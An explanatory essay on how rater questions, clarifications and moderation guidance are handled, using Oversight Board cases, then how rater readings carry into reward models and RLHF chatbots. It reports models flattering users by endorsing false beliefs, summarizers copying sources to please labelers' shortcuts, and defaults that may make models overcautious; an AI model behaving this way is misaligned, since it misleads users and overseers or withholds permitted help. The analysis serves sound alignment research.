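If a team labels 2,000 answers a day, a disputed rule affects 1% of them, and the rule's author takes four days to reply, the team will have guessed at 80 more labels by then. Projects can also end within days, as some of Mercor's do, so a ruling may arrive after the raters have left. The time limit for a reply therefore has to be shorter than the time the batch takes, and someone has to decide how to label disputed items in the meantime.

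For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts labeled the behavior of AI agents that operate phones. They labeled every case and flagged any they were unsure about, and a third expert decided the flagged cases. *PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) gave raters judging whether an AI agent had leaked private information a button marked "Unsure / Flag for Review". The researchers read every "unsure" judgment and dropped those they confirmed from the dataset. Each rater handled only six items, so sending back answers would have been of little use. Meta's default is to remove a post that mentions a terrorist group if the user's intention is unclear.

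| Treatment of the waiting item | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| No label until someone rules | No guess gets into the training data | The batch may ship without the hardest cases |
| Provisional label with a flag | The author can see how raters first read the rule | The guess becomes permanent if nobody rules |
| Fixed default, such as "violation" | Fast and the same for everyone | A model may learn to be overcautious in unclear cases |
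| Drop the judgment | Cheap and quick | The author may never learn that the rule was unclear |

A provisional label with a flag seems the best choice for most projects, as long as the software keeps flagged items out of the training data until someone has ruled on them.

### How often raters flag

No AI lab appears to have published how often its raters flag cases, how often they skip them or how long they wait for a reply, and academic papers don't provide these figures either. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used a language model to extract details of 2,667 labeling tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers usually reported how many items people labeled, but often left out how the researchers had trained the raters or settled disagreements. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* paper (2025), on a set of reward models, reports that its trained raters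 "consistently encountered" ambiguous preference pairs, but gives no rate. Tamber and colleagues don't report how many judgments raters marked unsure.

A project could collect these figures fairly easily. For *UrduMMLU* (2026), a set of multiple-choice questions in Urdu, two people checked each question, and either could flag it with or without answering it. The project treated these flags separately from differences between the two people's answers.

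Other projects escalate cases without a rater having to ask. For *OSReward* (2026), three people judged each of 1,128 recordings of AI agents operating computers, and the 282 recordings (25%) on which they weren't unanimous went to a further review. Disagreement is a crude sign of difficulty. When the researchers re-examined 373 candidates for a harder version of the test, they returned 89 to the main set, some because the disagreement hadn't reflected real difficulty and others to keep the test balanced.

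### Why hard cases stay at the bottom

The people checking *UrduMMLU* aimed to spend 15 to 30 seconds on each question, including any time spent looking up the answer. They could add a short note to a flag and email the administrators about cases they couldn't resolve. The project put accuracy ahead of speed, but a three-minute email takes as long as checking 6 to 12 questions, so a rater with a quota would have a strong reason not to write one. Facebook (2018) denied that its moderators had quotas and said it encouraged them to take the time they needed. Moderators who worked for its vendors described constant pressure over accuracy scores, which could also discourage questions. Tight time estimates, a common complaint among the US data workers in the Communications Workers of America survey, could have the same effect.

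Raters may also worry that asking questions makes them look bad. A lead who gets ten flags from one rater and none from the others could easily conclude that the rater is slow to learn. The PLLuM team's senior reviewers treated an unusually high skip rate as a reason to audit both the difficulty of the sample and the rater's workload, which is kinder than auditing the rater alone. There is little direct evidence of how often embarrassment keeps raters from asking questions, but it very likely does, since companies in this line of work end contracts without explanation.

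People also stop asking when nobody answers. Some vendors have no channel for clarifications, according to one interviewee in *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025). The Sama labeler who asked OpenAI about a rape scene had a channel but no recorded reply. Outside organizations that report dangerous posts to Meta have had the same trouble. In *Safety at Stake* (2023), a report by the media nonprofit Internews, one of them complained that it often got no answer and that an answer could take five months. This is one partner organization's experience, not a rater's, but a rater who waited that long for a ruling would already have decided without it.

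Raters probably never escalate most unclear cases, because they don't notice that anything is unclear. Another interviewee in the study of perception systems described instructions that told people to label "relevant" pedestrians without strictly defining the word, and people interpreted it differently. Someone who takes "relevant" to mean "on the road" will leave out a pedestrian on the sidewalk without seeing any ambiguity.

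The real rates are unknown, so the figures here are hypothetical. If 5% of 10,000 answers are ambiguous, and raters notice and flag a fifth of those, they flag 100 answers. The other 400 go unflagged, so their labels, 4% of the total, depend on raters' own interpretations of the instructions. If half of the raters who notice a problem don't flag it, that share rises to 4.5%. Replying to every flag within an hour would improve the 100 flagged labels but not the other 400, unless someone uses the flags to find similar answers.

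Having three people label each answer helps catch more of the ambiguous ones. If each rater notices a fifth of the 500 ambiguous answers, at least one of them will flag about 244. Escalating every answer on which the raters disagree catches even more. With the same 60–40 split between strict and lenient readers as in the voting example, three raters chosen at random will disagree on about 72% of the ambiguous answers, or 360. Both calculations assume that raters judge independently. If they all learned the same reading from one team lead, they will agree and no answers will be escalated.

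### The newspaper post in Urdu

On January 20, 2022, an Urdu-language newspaper based in Hyderabad, India, posted on Facebook that a Taliban spokesman had announced the reopening of schools and colleges for girls and women. Someone began to report the post but never finished, and this triggered an automatic filter that sent it to an Urdu-speaking moderator. The moderator removed the post that day for praising a terrorist organization, and Meta restricted the account of the person who ran the page. The newspaper appealed the next day, and a second Urdu speaker upheld the removal.

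*Mention of the Taliban in news reporting* (2022) is a ruling by the Oversight Board, which can overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts. Meta's policy allowed people to report on terrorist groups, but its internal guidance didn't define reporting, and it defined praise broadly enough to cover anything that "makes people think more positively about" such a group. The Board said it understood why both moderators who reviewed the post had called it praise. Neither had an obvious reason to escalate it, and they would have scored perfectly on any measure of agreement. Meta couldn't explain their decisions, because moderators don't have to record reasons beyond the rule they think a post breaks.

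The post then entered a queue for removals that might be mistakes, which Meta calls High-Impact False Positive Override. Software ranks the posts in it by factors such as how sensitive the topic is, how many views they are likely to get and who posted them. About 300 people had seen the newspaper's post, and it ranked too low for anyone to review it. Meta told the Board that in mid-2022 it had fewer than 50 Urdu-speaking reviewers for this queue, who also worked on other queues. The number may have been different in January, when the post was waiting. The Board thought that a news outlet's report on a matter of public interest should have ranked high enough to get a review, so the ranking was at fault as well as the staffing.

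Meta reviewed the post again only after the newspaper appealed to the Board, and restored it on February 25, 36 days after removing it. The Board overturned the original decision in September and recommended a narrower definition of praise, clearer guidance on reporting and more reviewers for the queue in every language.

Meta kept a list of pages, including a few news outlets, whose posts it would not remove until one of its regional teams and then a team of specialists had both found a violation. The Board thought the Hyderabad newspaper's post would probably have stayed up if the paper had been on the list. Access to the people best able to settle a hard case depended on who had posted it rather than on how hard the case was.

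This is one case, chosen by the Board because something had gone wrong, but it shows how a misreading can pass through two people and an error-correction system without anyone asking a question. The misreading came to light because the newspaper persisted, and a rater's label has nobody to contest it that way.

### Asking what went wrong

Meta's *How review teams work* describes how the company ordinarily handled difficult posts as of November 2024. Moderators worked through a queue. If Meta's software couldn't determine whether a post was, for example, bullying, the company sent it to a team with the right language and subject knowledge, which could pass it to specialists in Global Operations or Content Policy. Meta has since handed much of this work to AI.

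Meta also reviews enforcement problems every week, and has published the questions it works through in *How Meta reviews content enforcement issues* (2024):

1. Is there a problem with the product? If people can't report messages on Messenger, for example, the product team adds a way to do it.
2. Is there a problem with how the policy is written? If the rules don't cover a kind of harmful post, Meta works with outside experts to rewrite them.
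3. Is there a problem with how Meta enforced the policy? If a word is missing from the list of slurs, Meta updates its internal documents and trains moderators.
4. Is there a problem with how Meta reviewed the post? If software misunderstood an image with a caption, Meta invests in better software.

If the answer to all four is no, people simply disagree with the outcome. An AI company could ask nearly the same questions about a disputed label, replacing the product with the rating form and the internal documents with the rater instructions. This would help it distinguish a badly written rule from a value that people don't share.

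The Urdu case shows why it is better to answer all four questions each time than to stop at the first yes. The answer to the second question is yes, because the definition of praise was too broad. Reviewers who stopped there would rewrite the definition, but moderators would still have no explanation of "reporting" and the queue would still have too few Urdu speakers. Meta audits decisions and also has a tool that lets moderators comment on its policies. The audits matter more for the 400 private readings, because an auditor can pick an item even if nobody has noticed a problem with it.

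### Deciding centrally or trusting experienced raters

Meta told the Board that it prefers moderators not to infer users' intent, because this "helps to reduce subjectivity, bias, and inequitable enforcement" and lets the company apply its rules to a huge number of posts. The same reasons support having one policy owner settle every unclear case. If each vendor's senior raters decide for themselves, a company with four vendors may end up with four policies that it did not choose. A central owner also sees flags from every team and can notice when thirty people have had trouble with the same phrase.

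But a central owner can be slow and may not understand the case. Somebody in California who doesn't read Urdu has to rely on a translation to tell a news report from propaganda. An experienced Urdu-speaking moderator could probably have told the difference in a minute from the newspaper's name and the post's style, if the rules had allowed it. The PLLuM team had its senior reviewers send borderline cases about bias, false claims or current events to an ethics lead or to language experts. It also gave sensitive prompts only to in-house staff with extra training, which meant that many hard cases started with someone qualified to judge them.

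Who should answer an escalated question depends on what is unclear. Experienced raters who know the language should settle factual questions, such as whether a sentence is sarcastic or a source is a real newspaper. Whether search tips count as help depends on what the company wants, so leads who decide it themselves are making policy, however good their judgment. To keep the work moving, a lead could give a provisional answer that stands until the policy owner confirms or reverses it, with a limit of perhaps two days.

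A company can also test how far to trust a lead by having the lead and the policy owner independently decide the same 50 escalated cases. If they agree on 45 and the other five all concern search tips, the lead can rule on everything else, and the owner can keep deciding cases about search tips.

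## Keeping a consistent record of clarifications

After the policy's author rules that search tips count as help, someone has to record the ruling where the next rater will find it. Such a ruling, called a clarification, settles how a clause applies to a kind of case without changing the clause's wording. A busy project might produce several a week, so after a year its raters could be working from a few pages of policy and a few hundred clarifications.

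Raters will probably follow the clarifications more closely than the policy. A clause about harmful requests takes some thought to apply, but with a clarification such as "search tips count as help", a rater can choose a label in seconds, and the auditor who scores the rater is likely to use the same clarifications. The company usually wants raters to work this way. But many people may have debated the policy before approving it, while a clarification can be one employee's reply to a chat message, and perhaps nobody has read all the clarifications together.

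### Facebook's layers of guidance

Facebook's moderators had at least two internal texts besides the public Community Standards. The Internal Implementation Standards were a more detailed version of the rules, and Known Questions, a document of about 15,000 words, gave further guidance on difficult points. Known Questions takes about an hour to read, but Miguel, the moderator in Phoenix, spent less than 30 seconds on each post. Moderators had to consult it every day until 2018, when Facebook merged it into the internal guidelines to make it easier to search.

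In April 2018 Facebook published what it described as its internal guidelines. In *Publishing Our Internal Enforcement Guidelines and Expanding Our Appeals Process*, Bickert, who ran global policy, explained that publishing them would help people understand the rules better and let experts suggest improvements. Bickert said that the public standards now "closely mirror our internal guidelines" and that all moderators used the published text. Facebook also promised a searchable archive of changes.

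The moderators Newton interviewed the following winter described a less orderly system. Official changes usually came every other Wednesday, but guidance on developing issues arrived almost daily, often through Workplace, Facebook's social network for companies. Workplace ranked posts by how many people reacted to them, so an old instruction could appear above the one that replaced it. Six current and former employees said they had made mistakes because of an outdated post. During events such as the 2017 Las Vegas shooting, managers would tell moderators to remove a video and, a few hours later, to leave it up. Both instructions may have been sensible at the time, but nobody marked the first one as replaced.

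Moderators also settled questions among themselves, and managers sometimes had to walk the floor to correct them. Every moderator Newton asked said Cognizant's managers discouraged them from taking questions to Facebook. When the standards didn't mention erotic asphyxiation, a team leader decided that images of choking could stay up unless the fingers pressed into the skin. The rule was precise and usable, but Facebook may not have known about it.

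### The Goebbels quotation

In October 2020 a Facebook user posted a quotation, wrongly attributed to the Nazi propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels, about appealing to emotion instead of intellect. The user meant to compare the quotation's message with Donald Trump's presidency, and friends who commented seem to have understood. Facebook removed the post for supporting a dangerous individual. The same user had posted the quotation two years earlier without trouble, and Facebook's "memory" feature had suggested sharing it again.

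The Oversight Board's *Case Decision 2020-005-FB-UA* describes several rules that moderators applied and users couldn't read. Facebook had privately designated Goebbels as a dangerous individual. It treated any quotation attributed to such a person as support, even if the attribution was false, unless the post made another purpose clear. Moderators judged the post alone and ignored the comments. Facebook publicly asked users to explain themselves when they posted a dangerous group's symbols, but not when they posted quotations. It also banned "praise" and "support" without publicly defining them, although its Internal Implementation Standards contained definitions.

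The Board reversed the removal and recommended that Facebook publish definitions consistent with its internal ones, which Facebook did in June 2021. Facebook refused to publish its list of dangerous people and groups. The company, by then renamed Meta, argued that publishing the list could endanger its staff and make it harder to keep up with people who evade the rules (Meta, 2021). That is a fair reason to hide the list but a weaker one to hide the rule on quotations, because honest users need to know that they should add a sentence of context. An extremist could add an insincere sentence, but moderators would at least have some context to judge.

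### The lost guidance on Abdullah Öcalan

Abdullah Öcalan, a founding member of the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), has been in prison on the Turkish island of Imrali since 1999. Facebook designated him as a dangerous individual. In 2017, partly because of international concern about his solitary confinement, Facebook wrote guidance allowing users to discuss the conditions in which designated people are held. Users could also call for a terrorist's release if the post argued for peace or debated the imprisonment. If a post did neither, moderators had to treat the call as support and remove it.

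According to the Oversight Board's *Öcalan's isolation*, Facebook failed to transfer the guidance when it switched to a new review system in 2018. It also had not shared the guidance across its policy team. A copy remained in an annex to the training materials, but moderators were unlikely to find it there during ordinary work.

In late January 2021, someone in the United States shared a photo of Öcalan on Instagram with the words "y'all ready for this conversation". The caption called for an end to his isolation and suggested ways to discuss it, including protests, legal action, reading groups and memes. It didn't mention the PKK, ask for his release or endorse violence. Facebook's software flagged the post, and a moderator removed it on February 12 as a call to support Öcalan and the PKK. The user appealed, and Facebook said it couldn't review the decision because of the pandemic. A second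 moderator reviewed the decision anyway and upheld it.

Facebook had lost the exception for about three years. It found the 2017 guidance only after the Board had taken the case, while preparing its explanation, and restored the post on April 23, after 70 days. The case concerned the same prisoner whose treatment had prompted the guidance.

The Board thought the post should have stayed up even without the exception, because calling for a conversation about solitary confinement doesn't support the PKK's violence. So the missing guidance was only one cause of the mistake, along with a broad definition of "support" and a habit of removing posts in doubtful cases. The Board also argued that Facebook might have discovered its error much sooner if the exception had been public, because users could have pointed to it when they appealed.

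On June 29, more than two months after restoring the post, Facebook still hadn't returned the guidance to moderators. In August it promised to do so within two weeks, and in November it reported having shared an updated version with its moderation teams worldwide. Facebook had also begun searching for other lost guidance before the Board announced its decision in July. Meta (2022) reported that moderators were applying all its established policies correctly, but that it had found and fixed two pieces of outdated guidance in training materials. It thought these had affected few decisions, if any, because moderators had newer guidance on the same topics, which it didn't name.

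The most useful fix came in December 2021, when Meta added a sentence to its public policy saying that users may discuss designated people's human rights. Anyone can now see if Meta removes it. A month earlier, Meta had added a missing exception for satire to its public hate speech policy.

### What happened to the old labels

The Board also asked Facebook to remove wrong decisions from the data that trained its automatic filters. Meta refused in *Support of Abdullah Öcalan, Founder of the PKK*, explaining that moderators answer a set of guiding questions about each post and that their answers help train the filters. The 2017 guidance was supplementary material and not one of the questions, so Meta concluded that no training data had directly resulted from it.

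This argument is hard to accept because a moderator who doesn't know about an exception will answer the guiding questions differently, and Meta says those answers go into training. The moderators who removed the Öcalan post presumably recorded a violation, and the filter could have learned from their answers. The effect may have been tiny, since posts about prisoners' conditions are a small part of what Facebook's moderators see, but Meta didn't report measuring it. The Oversight Board (2023) judged Meta's response "Not Comprehensive". According to a summary by CYRILLA, a database of digital rights law, the Board raised the refusal again in a later case about excessive enforcement, including by automated systems.

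Meta probably couldn't have corrected the data. It told the Board that it was "not technically feasible" to work out how many posts moderators had removed while the guidance was missing. It didn't track error rates for individual rules within the policy, or for exceptions that existed only in internal guidance. It recorded each removal only under a broad policy covering terrorists, criminals and hate groups, so nobody could pick out the few that concerned prison conditions.

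### A record that someone can correct

The privacy clause from the calibration session shows what a better record could look like. The clause forbids answers that reveal personal details about "private individuals", and its author has ruled on that phrase three times:

| No. | Date | Ruling | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | March 3 | Details of someone's public role are allowed. Any other detail is a violation unless the person published it. | People can be public in only one part of their lives. | Amended by 47 |
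| 47 | March 10 | Facts that are already widely known are also allowed. | Repeating a film star's birthday harms nobody. | Amended by 58 |
| 58 | May 5 | A fact that became widely known through a leak is still a violation. | Otherwise, a leak would justify spreading itself further. | In force, with 41 and 47 |

Entry numbers give raters and auditors a short way to cite the ruling they applied. The reasons recorded with each ruling let raters judge cases that the author never considered. Every entry is linked to the phrase "private individuals", so anyone who rewrites the clause can see which rulings to reconsider. Raters should see only one combined text of the rules in force, since few of them will combine three entries correctly under time pressure. The older versions should be archived because thousands of labels depend on them.

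Dating each ruling lets the team identify the labels it affects. Ruling 47 loosened the rule, so the team needs to recheck answers that raters marked as privacy violations between March 3 and March 10, which are easy to find. Ruling 58 tightened it, so the mistakes are among the answers that raters passed between March 10 and May 5. These are harder to find because raters don't usually record which clauses they considered before passing an answer.

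At 2,000 answers a day, the team labeled 80,000 answers in those eight weeks. Rechecking them all at a minute each would take more than 1,300 hours. If raters had ticked a box whenever the privacy clause came up, and that happened in 2% of answers, the team would have 1,600 to recheck, which would take about 27 hours. Without the box, software could search the passed answers for names and addresses, though it would miss some. A company that can't do either should drop the doubtful answers from the training data, because leaving them in would teach the model that leaked addresses are acceptable.

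Each ruling should also have a test item, a case that raters will get wrong if they don't know the ruling. The team can then test raters on all of these items whenever the software, vendor or document changes. If Facebook had kept a sample post about a prisoner's solitary confinement and tested moderators on it after the 2018 switch, it would probably have found the missing exception within weeks.

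Translation creates more versions of the rules. In 2021 Meta took four to six weeks to translate each update to its Community Standards into all available languages, so users in different countries could be reading different rules. The Board also recommended making the Internal Implementation Standards available in the languages in which moderators review posts, but Meta took no further action. A company whose raters work in several languages should give each translation the same number as the original ruling and its own date.

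### Examples without reasons

On January 7, 2025, Meta loosened its hate speech rules. Writing for Open Terms Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms, Schneider (2025) recorded the changes to the public text in *Meta removes many hate speech protections*. Meta renamed the section "hateful conduct", removed its references to offline violence and added explicit permissions, including one to call people mentally ill because of their gender or sexual orientation.

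Moderators also received training materials with hypothetical posts marked "Allow" or "Remove". The Intercept's *Leaked Meta Rules* (2025) describes some of these examples as convoluted or contradictory. According to the materials, Meta now allowed "ALL behavioral statements" about groups, so "Japanese are all Yakuza" and a post calling all immigrants thieves were both acceptable. But "Black people are all drug dealers" remained forbidden. The article doesn't mention whether the materials explained the difference.

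A moderator who then sees "Mexicans are all drug dealers" has to guess which example applies. The post resembles the allowed example if what matters is the nationality, and the forbidden one if what matters is the accusation of drug dealing. Two conscientious moderators could easily disagree, each citing an official example.

One example wrongly marked as allowed a post that used a slur for a transgender person beneath a photo of a 17-year-old girl. After The Intercept published the example, a Meta spokesperson said the company had meant it to illustrate a post that moderators should remove. A similar example, with the slur beneath a photo of high school students, was also marked "Allow", but the correction that The Intercept reports covers only the first. Moderators would need to know the reason for the correction to tell whether the second example still stood. As with the Öcalan guidance,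 Meta acknowledged the error only after outsiders got involved.

AI companies disclose less about their clarifications. OpenAI's Model Spec includes sample answers marked as good or bad, which work as published clarifications, and OpenAI dates its revisions. But the Spec omits some internal distinctions, and the guide for Project Lily became public only through a leak. OpenAI says the published text is consistent with its intentions, and Facebook made a similar claim in 2018. Facebook may well have believed it, but its public text didn't contain the exception for prisoners, and outsiders couldn't have known.

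### Deciding by precedent

Adding a rule for every hard case makes the second rulebook longer and creates new hard cases, as the exceptions to the privacy clause did. The alternative is to record each case with the decision and the reason, and have raters compare new cases with old ones. Courts in common-law countries work this way, and the Oversight Board does to some extent. Its Öcalan decision builds on its earlier finding that Facebook hadn't explained "support".

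The ruling on search tips shows how a rule differs from a precedent. Treated as a rule, "search tips count as help" would fail a chatbot that declines to tell a user how much of a drug would be fatal and then explains how to find a crisis line. Treated as a precedent, the ruling is that a particular answer failed because its search tips led to the harmful material it had just withheld. A rater comparing the two answers would notice that the crisis-line tips lead somewhere safe and would pass that answer.

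*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) tested the idea on a small scale by giving decision-makers similar past cases to consult when judging new ones. Both people and a language model came closer to a group's own judgments than they did with written rules alone. *Case Repositories* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes building a collection of cases for chatbots. Researchers would start with questions that people might ask, hold workshops with experts to identify the details that matter, have a language model generate variations, and ask the public to judge the results. This would produce precedents for situations that haven't come up yet, while a company that records only escalated cases learns about each problem after raters have met it.

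Precedents still leave raters with discretion, because they have to decide which old case is most similar. Meta's examples show how badly this matching can go when the reasons for past decisions are missing. Raters paid per task also don't have time to search a long list of cases, so the software would have to show them the closest two or three. Ratings would then depend partly on which cases the search tool selects, since a rater who sees only an answer that failed will probably fail the next one too.

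Cases and rules work well together. A team can use cases while it is still learning where the difficulties are, then write a rule once it has decided several cases the same way for the same reason. The rule then covers routine answers, and raters can still consult the cases for answers the rule fits badly.

### Overturning early rulings

Clarifications make labels consistent, and a model needs consistent labels to learn a rule. But the first ruling on a question usually comes from someone who has seen one case and has raters waiting for an answer. Raters then follow that ruling and auditors score them against it, so high agreement a year later shows only that raters learned the ruling.

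Courts have good reason to keep a doubtful precedent, because people have signed contracts and made plans that depend on it. Platforms have a weaker reason to keep a doubtful ruling, since users need to know what they may post. This reasoning hardly applies to training data, because people don't make plans based on how a chatbot's answers were labeled. An AI company can therefore reverse a bad ruling freely, as long as it corrects the labels that followed from it.

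Rechecking the labels that a ruling decided would usually take a manageable amount of time. If a ruling decides 1% of a team's 2,000 daily answers, it decides about 5,000 labels in a working year, and rechecking them at a minute each takes 83 hours. The more likely obstacle is that nobody knows which labels the ruling decided.

Frequent reversals also cause problems, as the moderators in Phoenix found. A company could announce ordinary changes on a fixed day every two weeks and reserve immediate changes for serious harm. It could also give each ruling an expiry date, perhaps six months away. Before that date, someone other than the ruling's author would review a sample of labels based on it and decide whether to write it into the policy, amend it or drop it. The company would then record its decision to drop a ruling, instead of losing track of it as Facebook did with its Öcalan guidance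 in 2018.

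## Tracing rater readings into the trained model

Suppose a company discovers that for three months its raters passed answers that declined dangerous requests but included tips on how to search for the information. The policy's author would have failed those answers. The company can correct the labels, but a chatbot trained with the old ones may already be giving similar answers. That depends on how much of the raters' interpretation the reward model learned, and how much of it the chatbot then learned from the reward model.

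### What the reward model learns from

For each preference pair, the reward model gets a prompt, two answers and a label. Training usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It gives every answer a score and assumes that the gap between two scores determines how often raters prefer one answer to the other:

chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

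Equal scores give 50%. Training adjusts the scores until these chances fit the labels as well as possible. If 70% of labels prefer one style of answer to another, the gap that fits best is:

score gap = ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) ≈ 0.85

The policy's wording is not an input to this calculation, so it can affect the scores only by changing which answers raters choose. Two companies with opposite clauses on search tips would get the same reward model if their raters somehow produced the same labels. A company that rewrites a clause without relabeling anything would get the same reward model as before.

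Some of OpenAI's raters favored a US suicide hotline wherever the user lived, a preference that could enter the trained model this way. Suppose that 70% of labels preferred an answer with the hotline's number to the same answer without it. The number then adds 0.85 points to the answer's reward. The labels don't show whether raters wanted a US number, any phone number or just some practical help. If nearly every phone number in the data is American, the reward model can't distinguish these preferences, and a user in Nairobi could get the US number too. That last step is an inference, because Mu and colleagues describe what their raters favored but don't report that a chatbot gave the number to people abroad.

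### How training enlarges a preference

Next, the company trains the chatbot to write answers that score highly. A penalty keeps it from drifting too far from the starting model, the version that existed before this stage. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use the standard formula for the result when training works perfectly:

chance of an answer after training ∝ chance before training × e^(score ÷ λ)

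The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", and λ is the strength of the penalty. A smaller λ lets the chatbot move further toward high scores. Suppose half of the starting model's answers include the hotline number and the answers are otherwise equally good. The odds that an answer includes the number start at 1 to 1, and training multiplies them by e^(0.85 ÷ λ). With λ = 1, the multiplier is 2.33, so 70% of the trained chatbot's answers include the number, the same as the share of labels that favored it. With λ = 0.2, the multiplier is about 69, and the share rises to 98.6%.

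The table shows the share of answers with the number after training, for different starting models and different majorities among the labels.

| Share before training | 60% of labels, λ = 1 | 60% of labels, λ = 0.2 | 70% of labels, λ = 1 | 70% of labels, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 88% | 70% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 14% | 46% | 21% | 88% |
| 1% | 1.5% | 7% | 2.3% | 41% |

With a weak penalty, the 30% of labels that went the other way barely show up in the trained model's answers. Majority voting makes this worse. If three raters judge each pair and the company keeps only the majority's choice, 78% of the combined labels favor the number, and with λ = 0.2 the first row's share rises to 99.8%. If every label favors the number, no finite score gap fits the data, so the gap keeps growing until training stops.

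The starting model matters as much as the labels. Shapira and colleagues show that training has almost no effect where the starting model already gives the same kind of answer nearly every time, because it produces hardly any other answers for training to make more common.

These figures depend on the assumptions that a single score per answer can explain all the raters' choices, that the company has unlimited labels, that the reward model fits them exactly, and that training finds the true optimum. Real projects meet none of these conditions fully. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, compared their trained models with the calculated optimum on a test task and found a significant gap after two million practice answers, though more training largely closed it. For summarizing, they set λ at 0.1 and 0.03, but they had also rescaled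 the scores, so those values aren't directly comparable with 0.2. The arithmetic is most useful for predicting the direction of a change and showing that a choice favored by a modest majority of raters can appear in nearly all of the model's answers.

### Copying, flattery and favorite words

Ziegler and colleagues saw this happen at OpenAI when they trained GPT-2, an early language model, to summarize news articles and Reddit posts. Labelers working through Scale AI picked the best of four summaries, and the largest training runs used 60,000 of these choices. The instructions didn't mention copying. They described a good summary as useful, accurate about the important points and clear on its own, and a bad one as containing information that wasn't in the text.

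The trained summarization models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% of the time for news. Labelers preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news.

The researchers offer two explanations. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and labelers had instructions to penalize inaccuracy. The researchers checked 30 summaries per dataset from each model. The copying models' summaries were accurate in 26 cases on one dataset and 29 on the other, while the starting model's were accurate in 6 on each. On this account, the labelers followed the instructions, and the researchers had forgotten to say that summaries should reword the source.

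But that doesn't explain why labelers also preferred the first three sentences of a news article to a human-written summary 89% of the time. The researchers suspected that some labelers checked mainly for copying, because it is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. They admitted that they had failed to catch this mismatch between the quality they wanted the model to learn and the quality labelers evaluated. When researchers and labelers chose among the same four summaries, they picked the same one less than half the time, while two researchers agreed about 60% of the time. The instructions asked for accuracy and the trained model copied, but the experiment can't show how much each explanation contributed.

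An accident in the same project shows that labels can also convey a written rule accurately. Labelers on another task chose the happiest continuation of a story, with instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. A bug then reversed the sign of the reward, and the model learned to produce only sexually explicit text, however innocent the opening. The labels had evidently conveyed the rule very well, but the rule also left labelers little to interpret, so their reading of it nearly matched the text.

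Flattery is a more recent example. Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user also stated a wrong belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then drew several answers from a chatbot and kept the one that scored highest. As they drew more answers, the chosen one endorsed the false belief more often on the questions where scores favored agreement, and less often on the others.

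No sensible policy asks a chatbot to agree with false claims, but the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested scored agreement above correction on some questions, though not on most. They attribute this to raters, who may find agreement more supportive or may share the user's misconception. They cite Sharma and colleagues, who found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs, even after adjusting for truthfulness. They also suspect that the problem is worst when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did in 2022, but they didn't test this. Their experiment measured finished reward models and didn't trace the preference for agreement to particular labels, so pretraining could be responsible for some of it.

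The evidence that rater preferences shape a model's vocabulary is weaker than commonly believed. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 continue about 10,000 medical abstracts, one from before training on human preferences and one from after. The later version used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the earlier one. Because the versions also differ in other ways, the researchers built 30 pairs of abstracts of matching length, each with one abstract that used many of the overused words and one that used few. They asked 400 people from Africa and Southeast Asia, where AI companies often hire raters, which abstract they preferred. After excluding 187 participants, mostly for failing attention checks, the researchers found that 52.4% of the 4,039 remaining ratings favored the abstracts with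 more of the overused words.

With λ = 0.2, the formula would turn a 52.4% preference into a 62% share, so even a slight preference could matter. But the main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person gave up to 20. The researchers' second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, gives the same 52.4% with a standard error of about 1.6 points, so an even split is still quite plausible. In the pairs where one abstract contained "nuanced", the word whose use had grown most, participants chose that abstract only 46.6% of the time. They may have learned to associate the word with chatbots. Juzek and Ward also cite earlier research in which subtle preferences about formatting, such as bold type and emoji, led to substantial differences in how models wrote.

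### Raters, reward models and 21 principles

In *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) tried to measure whether models pick up a whole set of priorities from raters, rather than single habits such as copying or flattery. They used two datasets of preference pairs, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data and the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF. Their principles were 21 statements from an earlier project on public input, such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" and "The AI should be obedient to the user".

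GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, decided which answer in each pair better followed each principle, or that neither did. This sorted the pairs into three kinds:

- **Consensus:** at least one principle favors an answer and none favors the other. In the researchers' illustration, a reply of "911" beats "You should call the emergency telephone number".
- **Conflict:** principles favor different answers. Telling someone to take an aspirin is helpful, but telling them to see a doctor is better at referring them to experts.
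- **Indifference:** no principle favors either answer.

About 15% to 20% of pairs were conflicts, and the rest were cases of consensus or indifference. Where there was a consensus, the human choice went against it 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's data and 14.4% of the time for overall preferences in the PKU data.

The researchers then used the conflicts to rank the principles, the way chess ratings rank players by their wins and losses against each other. No principle won every conflict, but Anthropic's raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech came last, as one would expect in data about avoiding harm.

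Buyl and colleagues trained reward models on the labels and used them to train two small chatbots, built on Llama and Mistral models. They compared each model's ranking with the raters' by calculating the percentage of pairs of principles that the two rankings put in opposite order. Identical rankings score 0%, reversed ones 100%, and unrelated ones about 50%.

| | Went against consensus, Anthropic data | Ranking mismatch with raters, Anthropic data | Ranking mismatch with raters, PKU data |
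|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 28.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama reward model | 21.8% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Mistral reward model | 22.9% | 20.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama chatbot before training | 66.1% | 69.0% | 51.3% |
| Llama chatbot after training | 67.3% | 71.2% | 51.9% |
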